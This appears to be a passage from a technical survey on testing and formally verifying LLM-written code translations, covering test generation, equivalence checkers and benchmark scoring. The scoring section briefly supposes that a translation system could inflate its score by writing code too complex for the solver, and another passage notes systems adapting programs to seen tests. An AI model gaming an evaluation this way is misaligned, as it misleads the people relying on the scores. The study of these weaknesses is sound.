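The EvalPlus tests in several translation benchmarks come from a study of programs that LLMs wrote from descriptions. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, started from HumanEval's 164 Python exercises, which have 9.6 tests each on average. Every exercise has a reference solution, which can supply expected outputs just as a source program does. The new tests came from this procedure:

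1. ChatGPT read the reference solution and a few existing tests, and wrote about 30 new inputs meant to be difficult.
2. A program made small changes to those inputs according to their type. It raised or lowered a whole number by one, for instance, or removed or repeated part of a string or list.
3. Handwritten conditions such as `n > 0` removed invalid inputs. The researchers wrote these for 83 of the 164 exercises.
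4. The program kept changing inputs until it had about 1,000 more or an hour had passed.
5. The reference solution and the LLM's program ran on every input, and any difference in output counted as a failure.

This raised the average to 764 tests per exercise. The counts in the next table are calculated from the published percentages, with one program per exercise.

| Model | Passed the original tests | Passed all the tests | Passes that failed a new test |
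|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 145 | 125 | 20 (13.8%) |
| ChatGPT | 120 | 104 | 16 (13.3%) |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 120 | 106 | 14 (11.7%) |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 117 | 110 | 7 (6.0%) |
| StarCoder | 56 | 48 | 8 (14.3%) |

Some of these 2023 models changed rank between the original tests and the full set. Phind-CodeLlama, for example, went from three exercises behind ChatGPT to six ahead. As the earlier example of systems A and B showed, this can happen when one system's mistakes are harder to detect than another's.

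The reference solutions had mistakes too. Liu and colleagues rewrote all 164 and found that 18 of the originals were faulty. One was a function that checks dates, with a condition of this form:

```python
if month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the function rejects day 31 in every month, including 31 December 1999. None of the original tests exposed this bug. If a translation benchmark used the function as its source program, the expected output for that date would also be a rejection.

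### ProbeGen: reading both programs to find a difference

When ChatGPT wrote inputs for EvalPlus, it had not seen the programs that those inputs would test. A tester who reads both programs can aim at a place where they seem to differ. Allamanis and Yin (2025), in *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs*, automate this in a tool called ProbeGen:

1. An LLM reads the two programs and writes a short script that produces one or more inputs.
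2. ProbeGen runs both programs on the inputs and shows the LLM the outputs.
3. If all the outputs match, the LLM writes new inputs, taking the earlier results into account.
4. If an output differs, another prompt asks an LLM whether the difference matters, given the problem description. This removes invalid inputs and trivial differences.

The LLM was Gemini Flash 2.0, a small, cheap model. The search made up to 21 LLM calls for each program: three scripts in the first round, two follow-ups to each of those in the second, and one follow-up to each of the previous round's scripts in the third and fourth. In a trial of different search plans, extra rounds of feedback helped more than extra scripts in the same round.

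Allamanis and Yin ran ProbeGen on about 10,000 Python programs that LLMs had written for LBPP, a benchmark with unit tests and reference solutions. Among the programs that both ProbeGen and the unit tests could run, 44.4% passed the unit tests, and ProbeGen found a difference from the reference solution in 24.3% of those that passed. They reviewed a sample of the differences by hand and judged 77.1% to be real, which lowers the estimate to 18.7%. Without the check in step 4, the figure would have been 43%, so the method's accuracy depends mostly on recognising differences that don't matter.

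The search also missed mistakes. It found no difference in about a tenth of the programs that the unit tests rejected. A stronger model would probably miss fewer.

The 18.7% comes entirely from Python programs that LLMs wrote from descriptions, so it is not an estimate for translation. To get a wide range of mistakes, the prompts asked some of the LLMs to act as a "careless" or "tired" programmer. But the method suits translation well, because the LLM can read the source program and the translation together. If a Python program and its Java translation both use `%`, the LLM needs only one script to try a negative number.

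### Fuzzing a program and its translation

Running the same inputs through two languages is easy when both programs read text. It is harder when a function takes a list, a pointer or a structure with several fields, because each language stores these differently. Eniser, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Translating Real-World Code with LLMs*, solve this in Flourine, a tool that translates C and Go into Rust:

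1. An LLM translates the code. If the translation does not compile, the LLM receives the compiler's errors and tries to fix them.
2. A fuzzer generates values for the Rust function's arguments.
3. Flourine converts the values to JSON, a text format that most languages can read, and the source function reads them back as its own types.
4. Both functions run. Flourine compares their results, including any changes they made to their arguments or to global variables.
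5. If five minutes of fuzzing finds no difference, Flourine accepts the translation. Otherwise, it makes up to five attempts in total.

Eniser and colleagues tested five LLMs on 408 pieces of code from seven open-source projects, using four ways of responding to a failed check. Of the 8,160 experiments, 36.7% succeeded. The last column of this table combines the success rate with the published reasons for failure.

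| Final result | Share of failures | Share of all experiments |
|---|---|---|
| No version compiled | 7.0% | 4% |
| Flourine could not convert the data | 52.6% | 33% |
| The outputs differed | 40.3% | 26% |
| No difference found | – | 37% |

Flourine showed that about 27% of the translations that compiled were wrong, and it could not test another 35%. About 41% of those it could test were wrong. Eniser and colleagues did not first run these translations on an ordinary test, so the results do not show how many wrong translations a single test would have accepted.

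Giving the LLM a counterexample also worked less well than discarding the translation and repeating the original request. This is convenient for benchmarks, because a system that starts again without seeing the failed test cannot adapt its program to that test.

*Kaizen* (Ludwig, Anklesaria and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing ordinary tests with generated ones. It stud 16 scientific applications translated from CUDA, which runs programs on NVIDIA's graphics processors, to OpenMP, a more portable way of writing parallel programs. The translations came from three small LLMs trained for this task. The paper's tool makes many versions of each source program by renaming variables, adding unused code and making other changes that do not affect behaviour. An LLM translates the main computation in each version, and the tool runs the source and the translation on inputs it generates from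 rules for that application.

One application, `lif`, simulates neurons that cannot fire again for a short time after each signal. An LLM left out the line that counts down this waiting time:

```cpp
ref_time -= dt;
```

The translation compiled and passed all three of the developers' inputs that Ludwig and colleagues tried.

| Neurons per item | Items | Time steps | Source of the input | Translation |
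|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | Developers | Passes |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | Developers | Passes |
| 500 | 1,000 | 50 | Developers | Passes |
| 10 | 128 | 1 | Kaizen | Fails |
| 2,048 | 200 | 200 | Kaizen | Fails |

The developers' largest input simulates 500,000 neurons for 50 steps and does not reveal the mistake, while one of Kaizen's inputs reveals it with 1,280 neurons and a single step.

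Results vary sharply between applications. With the largest of the three LLMs, some translations compiled for 11 of the 16 applications. For four of these, more than 90% of the translations were correct; for two, about half were; and for the other five, none were. All 393 translations of `lif` compiled, but none matched the source on every input.

These zeros are hard to interpret. For three of the five applications, including `lif`, the generated inputs also exposed bugs in the developers' CUDA program. Ludwig and colleagues count a translation as correct only if it matches the CUDA program on every input, so one input that triggers such a bug could make a good translation count as wrong. The 393 versions of `lif` are also nearly identical, so they give much less evidence than 393 separate programs would.

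Testing took about 2.5 hours of processor time per version, or roughly 3,958 hours in total. Ludwig and colleagues write that the developers' inputs exposed none of the six kinds of mistake they describe, but they do not report what share of the translations that passed those inputs later failed.

### When tests decide what a model learns

Tests can also provide the reward in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model writes programs and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. A false positive makes a benchmark score slightly too high, but in training it rewards a mistake that the model may then make more often, which can affect thousands of later programs.

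Weak tests can also hide the difference between correct and wrong programs during training. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same problem and favour the ones with higher rewards. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, five correct and three wrong. If the tests accept all eight, every attempt gets the same reward, and these methods can't favour the correct ones.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added 430,215 correctness tests to the contest problems that Li and colleagues had collected for AlphaCode. An LLM wrote ten input generators for each problem, and each generator produced 15 candidate inputs. The researchers kept an input only if people's solutions to the problem gave the same output for it, and removed problems with unreliable tests or too few correct solutions.

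When Chambon and colleagues trained three models with the added correctness tests, the models scored between 1.1 and 2.0 points lower on LiveCodeBench than the same models trained with the original tests. Differences of about that size can arise by chance between training runs, so the results show no clear effect from the added tests. This may be because the problems already had a dozen or more tests each on average. Weak tests would probably do more harm in training on a benchmark with one sample test per problem.

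### Measuring the strength of a test suite

Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing, is the easiest measure of a test suite's strength. Flourine's inputs covered 97% of lines on average. *Guided Debugging of Auto-Translated Code Using Differential Testing* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a fuzzer that keeps changing inputs until they cover 90% of the translation's lines or a minute has passed.

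Tests with high coverage can still miss a mistake, as the byte-counting program showed. Wu and colleagues also remove inputs that contain punctuation, special characters or letters from less common languages. A filter like that could discard the emoji that exposed the program's mistake, without lowering coverage.

Mutation testing measures a test suite by planting faults. A tool makes many copies of a correct program and changes one detail in each, such as `<` to `<=`. The suite's score is the share of faulty copies that fail at least one test. This measures more than coverage does, because the fault must change an output that a test checks. But changing `<` to `<=` is not a typical translation mistake, so a tester measuring a suite for translation should plant faults such as a Java `/` in place of Python's `//`, or an `int` where the program needs a `long`.

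*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,006 contest problems in Rust, uses an LLM to write five plausible but faulty versions of each program. It keeps only the versions that pass some tests and fail others, which removes faults that are too obvious.

Running a suite on real wrong programs gives the most direct measure, because the share that pass is the wrong-program acceptance rate. Liu and colleagues compared all three measures while trying to shrink EvalPlus. They chose small sets of tests that each preserved one property of the full suite, then checked how many wrong programs each set still rejected. They measured coverage by branches, the paths a program can take at each decision. The last column shows how many of GPT-4's 20 extra failures each set caught.

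| Property the small set had to preserve | Tests per exercise | Extra GPT-4 failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Branch coverage | 11.3 | 4 of 20 |
| Planted faults caught | 11.4 | 9 of 20 |
| Other models' wrong programs caught | 13.8 | 16 of 20 |
| All three | 16.1 | 17 of 20 |
| None removed (full suite) | 764 | 20 of 20 |

GPT-4's own programs were not used to choose these tests, so the comparison is fair. Wrong programs from other models were by far the most useful for choosing tests, presumably because different LLMs make similar mistakes.

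The set of about 16 tests is almost certainly the one Pan and colleagues used for translation, since theirs also averages about 16. Its tests were selected from hundreds for their ability to reject wrong programs, so they are probably much better at it than 16 tests chosen at random.

### Why many similar tests add little

A hundred tests can be no better than one if they all catch the same mistake. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, measure this with a table that has a row for each wrong program and a column for each test. A 1 means that the program fails the test, and a 0 means that it passes. Here is such a table for three wrong Java translations of the remainder program:

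| Translation | `7 3` | `-7 3` | `-8 3` | `7 -3` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: prints `a % b` unchanged | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: adds `b` if the remainder is negative | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C: adds `b` if `b` is negative and the remainder is positive | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The columns for `-7 3` and `-8 3` are identical, so running both tests catches no more of these three programs than running either one. The test `7 3` catches none of them.

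The rows overlap too, because A's row is the sum of B's and C's. The table's rank is 2, meaning that it has at most two rows of which neither can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the other. Counting columns gives the same rank, so two columns, `-7 3` and `7 -3`, are enough to build all the others.

Two tests are therefore enough to reject every program in the table. A program that passed both `-7 3` and `7 -3` would have a 0 in both columns. Every other column is a combination of those two, so the program would have a 0 everywhere and pass the whole suite. In general, rejecting every wrong program that a suite can reject takes at most as many tests as the rank, and sometimes fewer.

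Luo and colleagues used this to build TC-Bench, a benchmark for test generators. They started from about 2.2 million submissions to programming contests and removed some, including wrong programs that failed more than 80% of the official tests. For each remaining problem, they chose a number of wrong programs equal to the rank, looking for ones that fail different tests. They measured the overlap between two programs by dividing the number of tests that both fail by the number that at least one fails. B and C have no overlap, so they would be a better choice than A and B.

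Filtering leaves 9,347 wrong programs for 877 problems, or about 11 per problem. On average, about 11 well-chosen official tests per problem would therefore be enough to reject them all. Choosing those tests, however, first requires running all the programs on all the tests.

This selection matters because common mistakes can dominate a simple count. Suppose that 90 of 100 wrong translations are like A and ten are like B. A suite of a thousand tests, all with a negative first number and a positive second, would reject the 90 like A but accept the ten like B. It would score 90% on the full set and 50% on a set with one of each. The best test generators that Luo and colleagues tried rejected only about 60% of the programs in TC-Bench.

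The method leaves a wrong program out of its table if the program passes all the official tests. The programs also come from people writing C++, so a suite that does well on TC-Bench could still miss mistakes that are specific to translation.

### Right answers that take too long

A translation can give the right output for every input and still be too slow to use. *TRACE* (Gong, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark first called TRACY, gives an example from the TransCoder test set. The source is a C++ program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers using Stein's algorithm, which repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger and halves the result while it is even.

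CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini both translated the program into Python, and both translations took 0.02 seconds on small tests. On 2,147,483,647 and 2,147,483,629, GPT-4o mini's translation still took 0.02 seconds, but CodeLlama's took 11.20 seconds. CodeLlama had moved the halving step outside the loop, so the loop only subtracted. The two numbers differ by 18, and subtracting 18 repeatedly from a number that large takes about 119 million steps.

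Gong and colleagues looked for inputs like this with a procedure that keeps the most demanding ones:

1. GPT-4o writes nine programs that generate large inputs, and each program runs three times.
2. The reference solutions in C++, Java and Python run on every input. An input stays only if all three finish without an error and give the same output.
3. The procedure keeps the five inputs that take the most time and another five that use the most memory.
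4. GPT-4o sees the best generators so far and writes new ones, for up to five rounds.

The benchmark has 1,000 translation tasks. On average, the new inputs take about nine times as long to run as the original tests. Gong and colleagues evaluated 28 LLMs and found that 23.5% of the correct translations took more than twice as much time or memory as the most efficient translation of the same program.

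The time limit determines whether a slow translation counts as wrong. Most users would accept a program that takes twice as long, but probably not one that takes 560 times as long.

Step 2 discards any input on which the reference programs' outputs differ, which makes the remaining inputs less useful for finding wrong outputs. For example, it discards a large number if the C++ reference overflows on it and the Python reference does not. This is sensible when measuring speed, but the discarded input may be valid, and it might be the one that shows that a translation from Python to C++ overflows. A benchmark therefore needs separate inputs for correctness and speed.

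### How to upgrade a one-test benchmark

These methods could be combined to improve a benchmark such as the CodeNet subset, which has 1,000 source programs and one test for each:

1. For each problem, write a checker that accepts an input only if it meets the limits in the problem statement. For problems with several right answers, also write a program that judges the output.
2. Ask an LLM for ten input generators per program and run each one 15 times. Some should produce random inputs. Others should aim at differences between languages, such as negative numbers, halves, very large products and accented letters, where the statement allows them.
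3. Run the source program twice on every valid input and save the output. Discard an input if the program crashes, gives two different outputs or, in C, performs an undefined operation. Do not discard it because programs in other languages disagree.
4. Collect about ten wrong translations of each program. These can come from published LLM output and from planted translation faults, and should include some that pass the original test. Set a quarter of them aside.
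5. Run the other three quarters on all the inputs, and choose a small set of tests that rejects every one of them. Add ten random tests to catch mistakes that nobody has seen yet. This might give about 25 tests per program.
6. Run the chosen tests on the wrong translations from the remaining quarter. The share that pass is an estimate of b, the wrong-program acceptance rate, which the formula for the true score requires.
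7. Take 200 translations that pass every test, and have an LLM read each one alongside its source program and search for a counterexample, as ProbeGen does. A programmer should confirm each counterexample before it becomes a new test.
8. Add two or three large inputs with a time limit based on the source program's running time, and report slow translations separately from wrong ones.

The estimate of b depends on which wrong translations are used in step 4. If they had all failed the original test, they would be easier to catch than the wrong translations the benchmark currently misses, and the estimate would be too low.

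The costs below assume one second per run, which is generous for most contest programs, and ten minutes to write each checker.

| Task | Amount of work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing checkers | Up to 1,000 | 167 hours of a programmer's time |
| Writing generators | 10,000 | 10,000 LLM calls |
| Getting expected outputs | 150,000 inputs, run twice | 83 processor-hours |
| Choosing and evaluating tests | 1.5 million runs | 417 processor-hours |
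| Searching for counterexamples | 200 translations | Up to 4,200 LLM calls, plus checking by a programmer |
| Scoring one translation system | 4,000 translations on 25 tests | 28 processor-hours, compared with 1.1 for one test |

A computer with 32 processors could do the 500 processor-hours of preparation in about 16 hours, so the main requirement is the programmer's time. An LLM could draft the checkers, leaving the programmer to compare each one with the problem statement. Xie and colleagues go further and require a computer-checked proof that every generator produces only valid inputs. Their suites average 246 tests per problem and cover 99.6% of lines, but building them first required a formal description of each problem's valid inputs.

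Systems that repair their own translations should generate their own tests or use a separate public set, so that no scoring test appears in a repair prompt. Keeping the scoring tests private would also stop later models from training on them, but other researchers would then have to send their translations to whoever runs the benchmark.

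## Proofs and model judgements of equivalence

Even 25 well-chosen tests leave almost all valid inputs untried. An equivalence checker treats the inputs as unknowns and searches for values that make the original program and its translation produce different outputs. If it proves that no such values exist, the translation is correct on every input the check covers.

### How a solver checks the remainder program

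The check has four steps:

1. Write each program as a formula that relates its inputs to its output.
2. Add the conditions that a valid input has to meet.
3. Add the condition that the two outputs differ.
4. Give everything to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas.

If the solver finds such values, they are a counterexample. If it shows that none exist, the programs agree on every valid input. It may also run out of time, which leaves the pair undecided.

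Take the program that prints `a % b`, and assume that b is not zero. Let r be the Java result. It is either zero or has the sign of a. The Python result, p, follows from it:

- p = r if r is zero or has the same sign as b
- p = r + b otherwise

The outputs therefore differ exactly when r is not zero and has the opposite sign to b. If a and b can be any 32-bit integers, a solver might return a = −7 and b = 3, which give r = −1 and p = 2. A tester can run both programs on `-7 3` to confirm that the outputs differ.

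Now suppose the problem statement limits a to non-negative numbers and b to positive ones. Then r cannot be negative, so r and b never have opposite signs and the solver finds no solution. This proves the translation correct for about 4.6 quintillion pairs of numbers without trying each pair, because one step of reasoning about signs covers them all.

The solver proves a statement about the formulas, so the proof applies to the programs only if the formulas encode them correctly. If the encoding used Python's rule for Java's `%`, the solver would "prove" the faulty translation correct. Running the programs would expose a false counterexample, but no equally simple check exposes a false proof.

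### Branches and loops

Symbolic execution is a way to get the formulas from a program. A tool runs the program with symbols in place of numbers. At each branch it follows both paths and records the condition that leads to each. The earlier repair of the remainder program, which adds b when the remainder is negative, has two paths:

| Path | Java prints | Python prints something else when | Counterexample |
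|---|---|---|---|
| r ≥ 0 | r | r > 0 and b < 0 | `7 -3` |
| r < 0 | r + b | b < 0 | `-7 -3` |

Both counterexamples need a negative b. If the statement allows only positive b, the two paths together prove that the repair is correct.

Loops are harder, because each possible number of rounds is a separate path. Bounded checking limits the number of rounds and replaces the loop with that many copies of its body. Consider a program that doubles a number n times:

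```python
n = int(input())
x = 1
for _ in range(n):
    x *= 2
print(x)
```

A Java translation that keeps x in an `int` is correct up to n = 30, but at n = 31 it prints −2,147,483,648. A checker limited to ten rounds, or to any number below 31, will miss the error.

If the problem statement limits n to 20, a checker that unrolls the loop 20 times can also prove that a 21st iteration never happens. This unwind check turns the bounded result into a proof for all valid inputs.

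| Check | What a success guarantees |
|---|---|
| Random testing | The programs agree on the inputs tried |
| Symbolic execution | They agree on every input that follows an explored path |
| Bounded checking | They agree on every input for which no loop exceeds the limit |
| Bounded checking with unwind checks | They agree on every input that the check can generate |

Some compilers come with a proof that they translate every program correctly. Nobody has such a proof for an LLM, which does not follow fixed translation rules. Researchers therefore use translation validation, which checks each translation separately, so a success with one program does not guarantee that the next will be translated correctly.

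### VERT: three levels of checking

Yang, Takashima and colleagues (2024), in *VERT*, applied translation validation to Rust programs that LLMs had translated from C, C++ and Go. Their tool, VERT, avoids comparing two languages directly:

1. A compiler turns the source program into WebAssembly, a low-level format that many languages support. A second tool, rWasm, converts that into Rust by fixed rules. The result is almost unreadable, but VERT trusts it to behave like the source.
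2. An LLM writes a readable Rust translation.
3. VERT tests both Rust programs on random inputs for up to two minutes.
4. If it finds no difference, it tries bounded checking, and then full checking with unwind checks. Each has a limit of two minutes.
5. If a check fails, the LLM tries again, up to 20 times. The prompt includes counterexamples from earlier attempts.

The next table shows the results for Claude 2, the best of the models tested. The totals are sums of the published rows and come to 1,430 programs, although the study's summary gives 1,394.

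| Source | Programs | Compiled | Passed random tests | Passed bounded checking | Passed full checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 569 | 539 | 295 | 233 | 19 |
| C | 520 | 339 | 209 | 193 | 15 |
| Go | 341 | 317 | 195 | 159 | 9 |
| All | 1,430 | 1,195 (84%) | 699 (49%) | 585 (41%) | 43 (3%) |

Current models would write far better translations, but the fall from 585 to 43 is due more to the checker. Of the programs it could not verify, 86% contained an explicit loop over their input.

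When Claude 2 could retry but did not see the counterexamples, 644 programs passed the random tests, but only 109 of them passed bounded checking. With counterexamples in the prompt, 699 passed the random tests and 585 of those passed bounded checking. A check that runs out of time produces no counterexample, so the improvement suggests that the checker had refuted many of the 535 programs that passed only the random tests in the first setting.

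Some of those programs may still be correct on every valid input. Like BabelCoder, VERT is not given the input limits in a problem statement, so it can reject a translation that crashes or gives a different output only on invalid inputs.

VERT counts timeouts as failures, so the main results do not separate refuted programs from undecided ones. Yang and colleagues do separate them for 14 C programs that make heavy use of pointers:

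| Result of bounded checking | Programs |
|---|---|
| Passed | 2 |
| Failed with a counterexample | 3 |
| Undecided after two minutes | 5 |
| Translation did not compile | 4 |

They then tried to prove the five undecided translations by hand with another tool, Verus, and succeeded with three. The other two use a kind of pointer that Verus did not support. For one of the three, a 15-line function that reads a number from text, the specification and proof took 92 lines.

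### RustAssure: comparing symbolic results

*RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025), a later system for translating C to Rust, uses symbolic execution to turn each C function and its Rust translation into formulas, which it represents as graphs. It counts the functions as equivalent if the graphs match after it removes differences that come only from the Rust compiler.

GPT-4o produced Rust that compiled for 158 of 176 functions from five C libraries. The symbolic results matched for 72% of those 158, or about 65% of all the functions.

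Not all of the rest were wrong. Two formulas such as x + x and 2x have different graphs but always give the same value. A solver would show that they are equal, but RustAssure compares graphs without one. On the two libraries for which Bai and Palit report precision, about 86% and 88% of the mismatches were real errors. A mismatch therefore has to count as undecided until somebody finds an input for which the outputs differ.

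One real error was in a function that reads the first character of a UTF-8 string. If the string is invalid, the C version returns −1 and stores the string's first byte. The LLM's translation left out the line that restores that byte, so on the bytes C2 41 the C version stores C2 and the Rust version stores 02. The library's own tests include invalid strings, but they check only that the function returns −1.

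RustAssure treats a call to another function as an unknown value, so it can check one function even when the rest of the translation does not compile. But a match then shows that the function is right only on the assumption that the functions it calls are right too.

### ForTress: proving a rule once

Proving every translation separately repeats work, because the same constructs appear in many programs. *ForTress* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has an LLM write reusable rules for translating Fortran into Python. An ordinary program applies the rules, so the same Fortran always produces the same Python. The LLM also tries to prove each rule correct or find a counterexample, and the proof checker Lean verifies the result.

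One rule translated Fortran's `ANINT` to NumPy's `np.round`. `ANINT` rounds halves away from zero, while `np.round` rounds them to the nearest even number, so 2.5 becomes 3 in Fortran and 2 in NumPy. Lean confirmed this counterexample and then a proof for a corrected rule. In Quantum ESPRESSO, a program for modelling materials, the faulty rule changed three values from −4 to 4.

Strong models still make this mistake. Dai and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 translate 50 snippets containing `ANINT` or a related function, six times each. Opus 5.5 averaged 34.5 mistranslations, compared with 46.5 for Opus 4.6.

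The rules came from translating parts of 15 scientific programs. On the tests run, the translated code gave exactly the same output as the Fortran, apart from cases where the Fortran read memory that it had never set. The audit of the rules was less complete:

| Result | Audit records |
|---|---|
| Proved | 121 (64.4%) |
| Outside what the Lean model covers | 25 (13.3%) |
| Unfinished | 42 (22.3%) |

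Of the 121 proofs, 41 hold only under extra conditions, and 31 came after a counterexample had led to a correction. One condition concerns array sections. In Fortran, `a(1:-1)` is empty, but Python counts negative positions from the end of a list, so a direct translation can select real elements. The proof assumes that this never happens, which has to be enforced outside the proof.

The proofs also use exact arithmetic, while real programs use floating-point numbers. Opus 5.5 sometimes translated `ANINT(x)` as `math.floor(x + 0.5)`. For the largest floating-point number below 0.5, the addition rounds up to 1, so the Python gives 1 where Fortran gives 0. In exact arithmetic the sum stays below 1 and the Python gives the right answer, so a Lean proof limited to positive x would succeed. Without that limit, the proof would fail even in exact arithmetic, because for x = −2.5 Fortran gives −3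 and the Python gives −2.

People still have to check that the Lean definitions match both languages and that each statement describes the intended rule. This took about one person-week for 193 rules. Most of this work can be reused for new programs. When Dai and colleagues set aside each of the 15 programs in turn, rules from the others covered more than 90% of the excluded program in 14 cases.

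### What blocks a proof across languages

A formula that treats Python integers as 32-bit values will hide every overflow. Even C and Rust integers need some alignment. WebAssembly has no separate type for unsigned integers, so VERT may need an extra assumption to keep values in the right range.

VERT can restrict strings to ASCII when the source is C, because otherwise a valid Rust string can crash the converted C program. This restriction would have hidden the earlier mistake where a Rust translation counted bytes instead of characters.

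An equivalence checker needs a formula for every library function that a program calls, or it has to treat the function's result as unknown. Libraries can also hide the contents of their data. *Validated Code Translation for Projects with External Libraries* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of encryption keys, which Go and Rust libraries store differently and let other code read only through certain functions. The paper's tool has an LLM write converters between the two formats and checks that a value is unchanged after conversion from Go to Rust and back. It then compares the programs' outputs on the project's unit-test inputs. The average success rate on six Go projects was 95.83%, but agreement on those inputs does not prove that the programs are equivalent.

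The `ForTress` model does not cover reading and writing files. To prove that two programs write the same file, a checker would have to represent the file's contents and the order of the writes.

**Memory.** C and Rust can arrange the fields of a structure differently. Two correct programs will also usually store the same data at different addresses, so a checker has to compare the data and ignore the addresses. C also allows a null pointer where safe Rust needs a separate type for a value that may be missing.

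Somebody has to turn the problem statement or documentation into conditions on valid inputs, such as b > 0. If the conditions are too loose, the solver returns invalid inputs as counterexamples. If they are too strict, it can prove a wrong translation correct.

These obstacles help explain why some recent translation systems rely on testing instead. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) describes a system for C and Rust whose "(weak) equivalence checking" consists of running both programs on automatically generated inputs.

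### Specifications that allow too much

Instead of comparing two programs, a checker can compare each one with a specification, a formal description of what the output should be. This works only if the specification is strict enough. Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025), in *VeriEquivBench*, give the example of a function that returns the larger of a and b, with the specification

result ≥ a

The correct function meets the specification, but so does one that always returns `a`. A checker could therefore prove that a source program and its translation both meet it even though they behave differently.

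VeriEquivBench requires a proof in both directions. Every output of the program must satisfy the specification, and every output that the specification allows must be the one the program gives. For a = 1 and b = 2, the specification above allows 1, 2 and 5, but the program returns only 2, so the second proof fails. A specification that passes is

result ≥ a, result ≥ b, and result = a or result = b

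A source program already determines one output for each input, so comparing it directly with the translation avoids this problem. The two-way test is also too strict when a problem has several right answers. For example, a specification for "print any shortest route" should allow more routes than any one program prints.

The benchmark has 2,389 problems, most from the programming website LeetCode. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 solved none of them in four attempts each, though it solved 75.81% of an older and simpler set. LLMs have since become much better at formal proof, and an LLM wrote the proofs that Lean accepted for ForTress.

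Specifications written by experts are not fully reliable either. Zeng and colleagues cite an analysis that found 10% of the expert-written specifications in one earlier benchmark to be wrong, and their own review found errors or ambiguities in another 18%.

### How to score undecided programs

Suppose a checker examines N translations, proves P, refutes R and leaves U undecided. The share that is truly correct lies between

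P / N and (P + U) / N

Leaving out the undecided programs gives P / (P + R). This is right only if undecided translations are correct as often as decided ones, which is unlikely.

Leaving undecided programs out of the score can bias it in either direction. One input is enough to refute a wrong translation, while confirming a correct one takes a complete proof, so the undecided programs may be mostly correct, and leaving them out would make the score too low. But undecided programs also tend to be long and full of loops, where LLMs make more mistakes, and leaving those out would make the score too high.

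The 14 pointer programs show the first effect. If a bounded pass counts as correct and a translation that does not compile counts as wrong, then 2 are correct, 7 are wrong and 5 are undecided. Leaving out the undecided programs gives a score of 22% (2 of 9). The three later proofs show that at least 5 of the 14 (36%) were correct.

Leaving out undecided programs can also put two systems in the wrong order:

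| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 50 | 75 |
| Refuted | 5 | 15 |
| Undecided | 45 | 10 |
| Score without undecided programs | 91% | 83% |
| Possible true score | 50–95% | 75–85% |

A appears to lead by eight points, but B could be ahead by as many as 35. A system could raise its score by writing code too complicated for the solver.

Counting undecided programs as failures, as VERT does, removes that incentive. It gives the lowest possible score and ranks B first in this example, but it also rejects every correct translation that the solver cannot decide.

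A benchmark should publish all three counts and then examine the undecided programs by other means, such as running them on a strong set of tests and having programmers review a sample of those that pass. Suppose all 45 of A's undecided translations pass the tests, and reviewers find that 12 of a random 15 are correct. The estimate for the whole group is then 36 correct, which gives A a score of 86%, with a margin of error of about eight points.

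### LLMs as judges of equivalence

An LLM can judge whether any two programs are equivalent, even if no solver can handle them. Several benchmarks measure how often these judgements are correct.

*EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,400 pairs of programs in six categories, each with 200 equivalent pairs and 200 that differ. Random guessing would score 50%. The best of the 17 models tested, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 78.0% overall.

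| Category | How the equivalent pairs differ | Best accuracy of any model |
|---|---|---|
| C | One version lacks code that has no effect | 68.8% |
| CUDA | A compiler has reorganised the calculation | 62.3% |
| x86-64 machine instructions | An optimiser has found a different sequence | 84.5% |
| Python, different solutions | Two people solved the same problem | 84.2% |
| Python, renamed variables | Only the names differ | 91.5% |
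| Python, both changes | Different solutions with renamed variables | 83.2% |

The models tended to judge programs not equivalent when their code looked different. On CUDA, o3-mini correctly classified 90.5% of the nonequivalent pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones. This is a serious weakness for judging translations, since a correct translation can look very different from its source.

Oza and colleagues built the CETBench benchmark by taking pairs of contest programs and making up to five small changes to them. Each of the seven types of change, such as swapping the two halves of an if-else statement, has a harmless version and a faulty one. The next table shows how often two models correctly judged Python pairs after the changes.

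| Original pair | Changes | Right verdict | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one program | Harmless | Equivalent | 97.0% | 90.5% |
| Two copies of one program | Faulty | Different | 81.0% | 93.0% |
| Two correct solutions | Harmless | Equivalent | 71.8% | 54.8% |
| Two correct solutions | Faulty | Different | 77.4% | 92.6% |

GPT-5.1 found more of the faults than GPT-4o but rejected 45% of the pairs of different but equivalent solutions. The prompts leave out the problem description, which may partly explain these rejections. Two correct solutions can behave differently on inputs that the problem does not allow, so a model that isn't given the input limits could reasonably judge them not equivalent.

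Comparing languages was harder. Before any changes, GPT-4o recognised about 66% of equivalent Java–Python pairs, compared with 73% of equivalent Python pairs.

Results from 2026 depend heavily on the programs tested. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) made one to five small changes to short Python exercises, and Qwen3-235B correctly judged whether the two versions were equivalent in 99.69% of pairs. Models sometimes reached the right verdict without finding the difference. Mistral-Small-24B was right about 94.71% of pairs but identified the change responsible in only 54.44% of those that differed.

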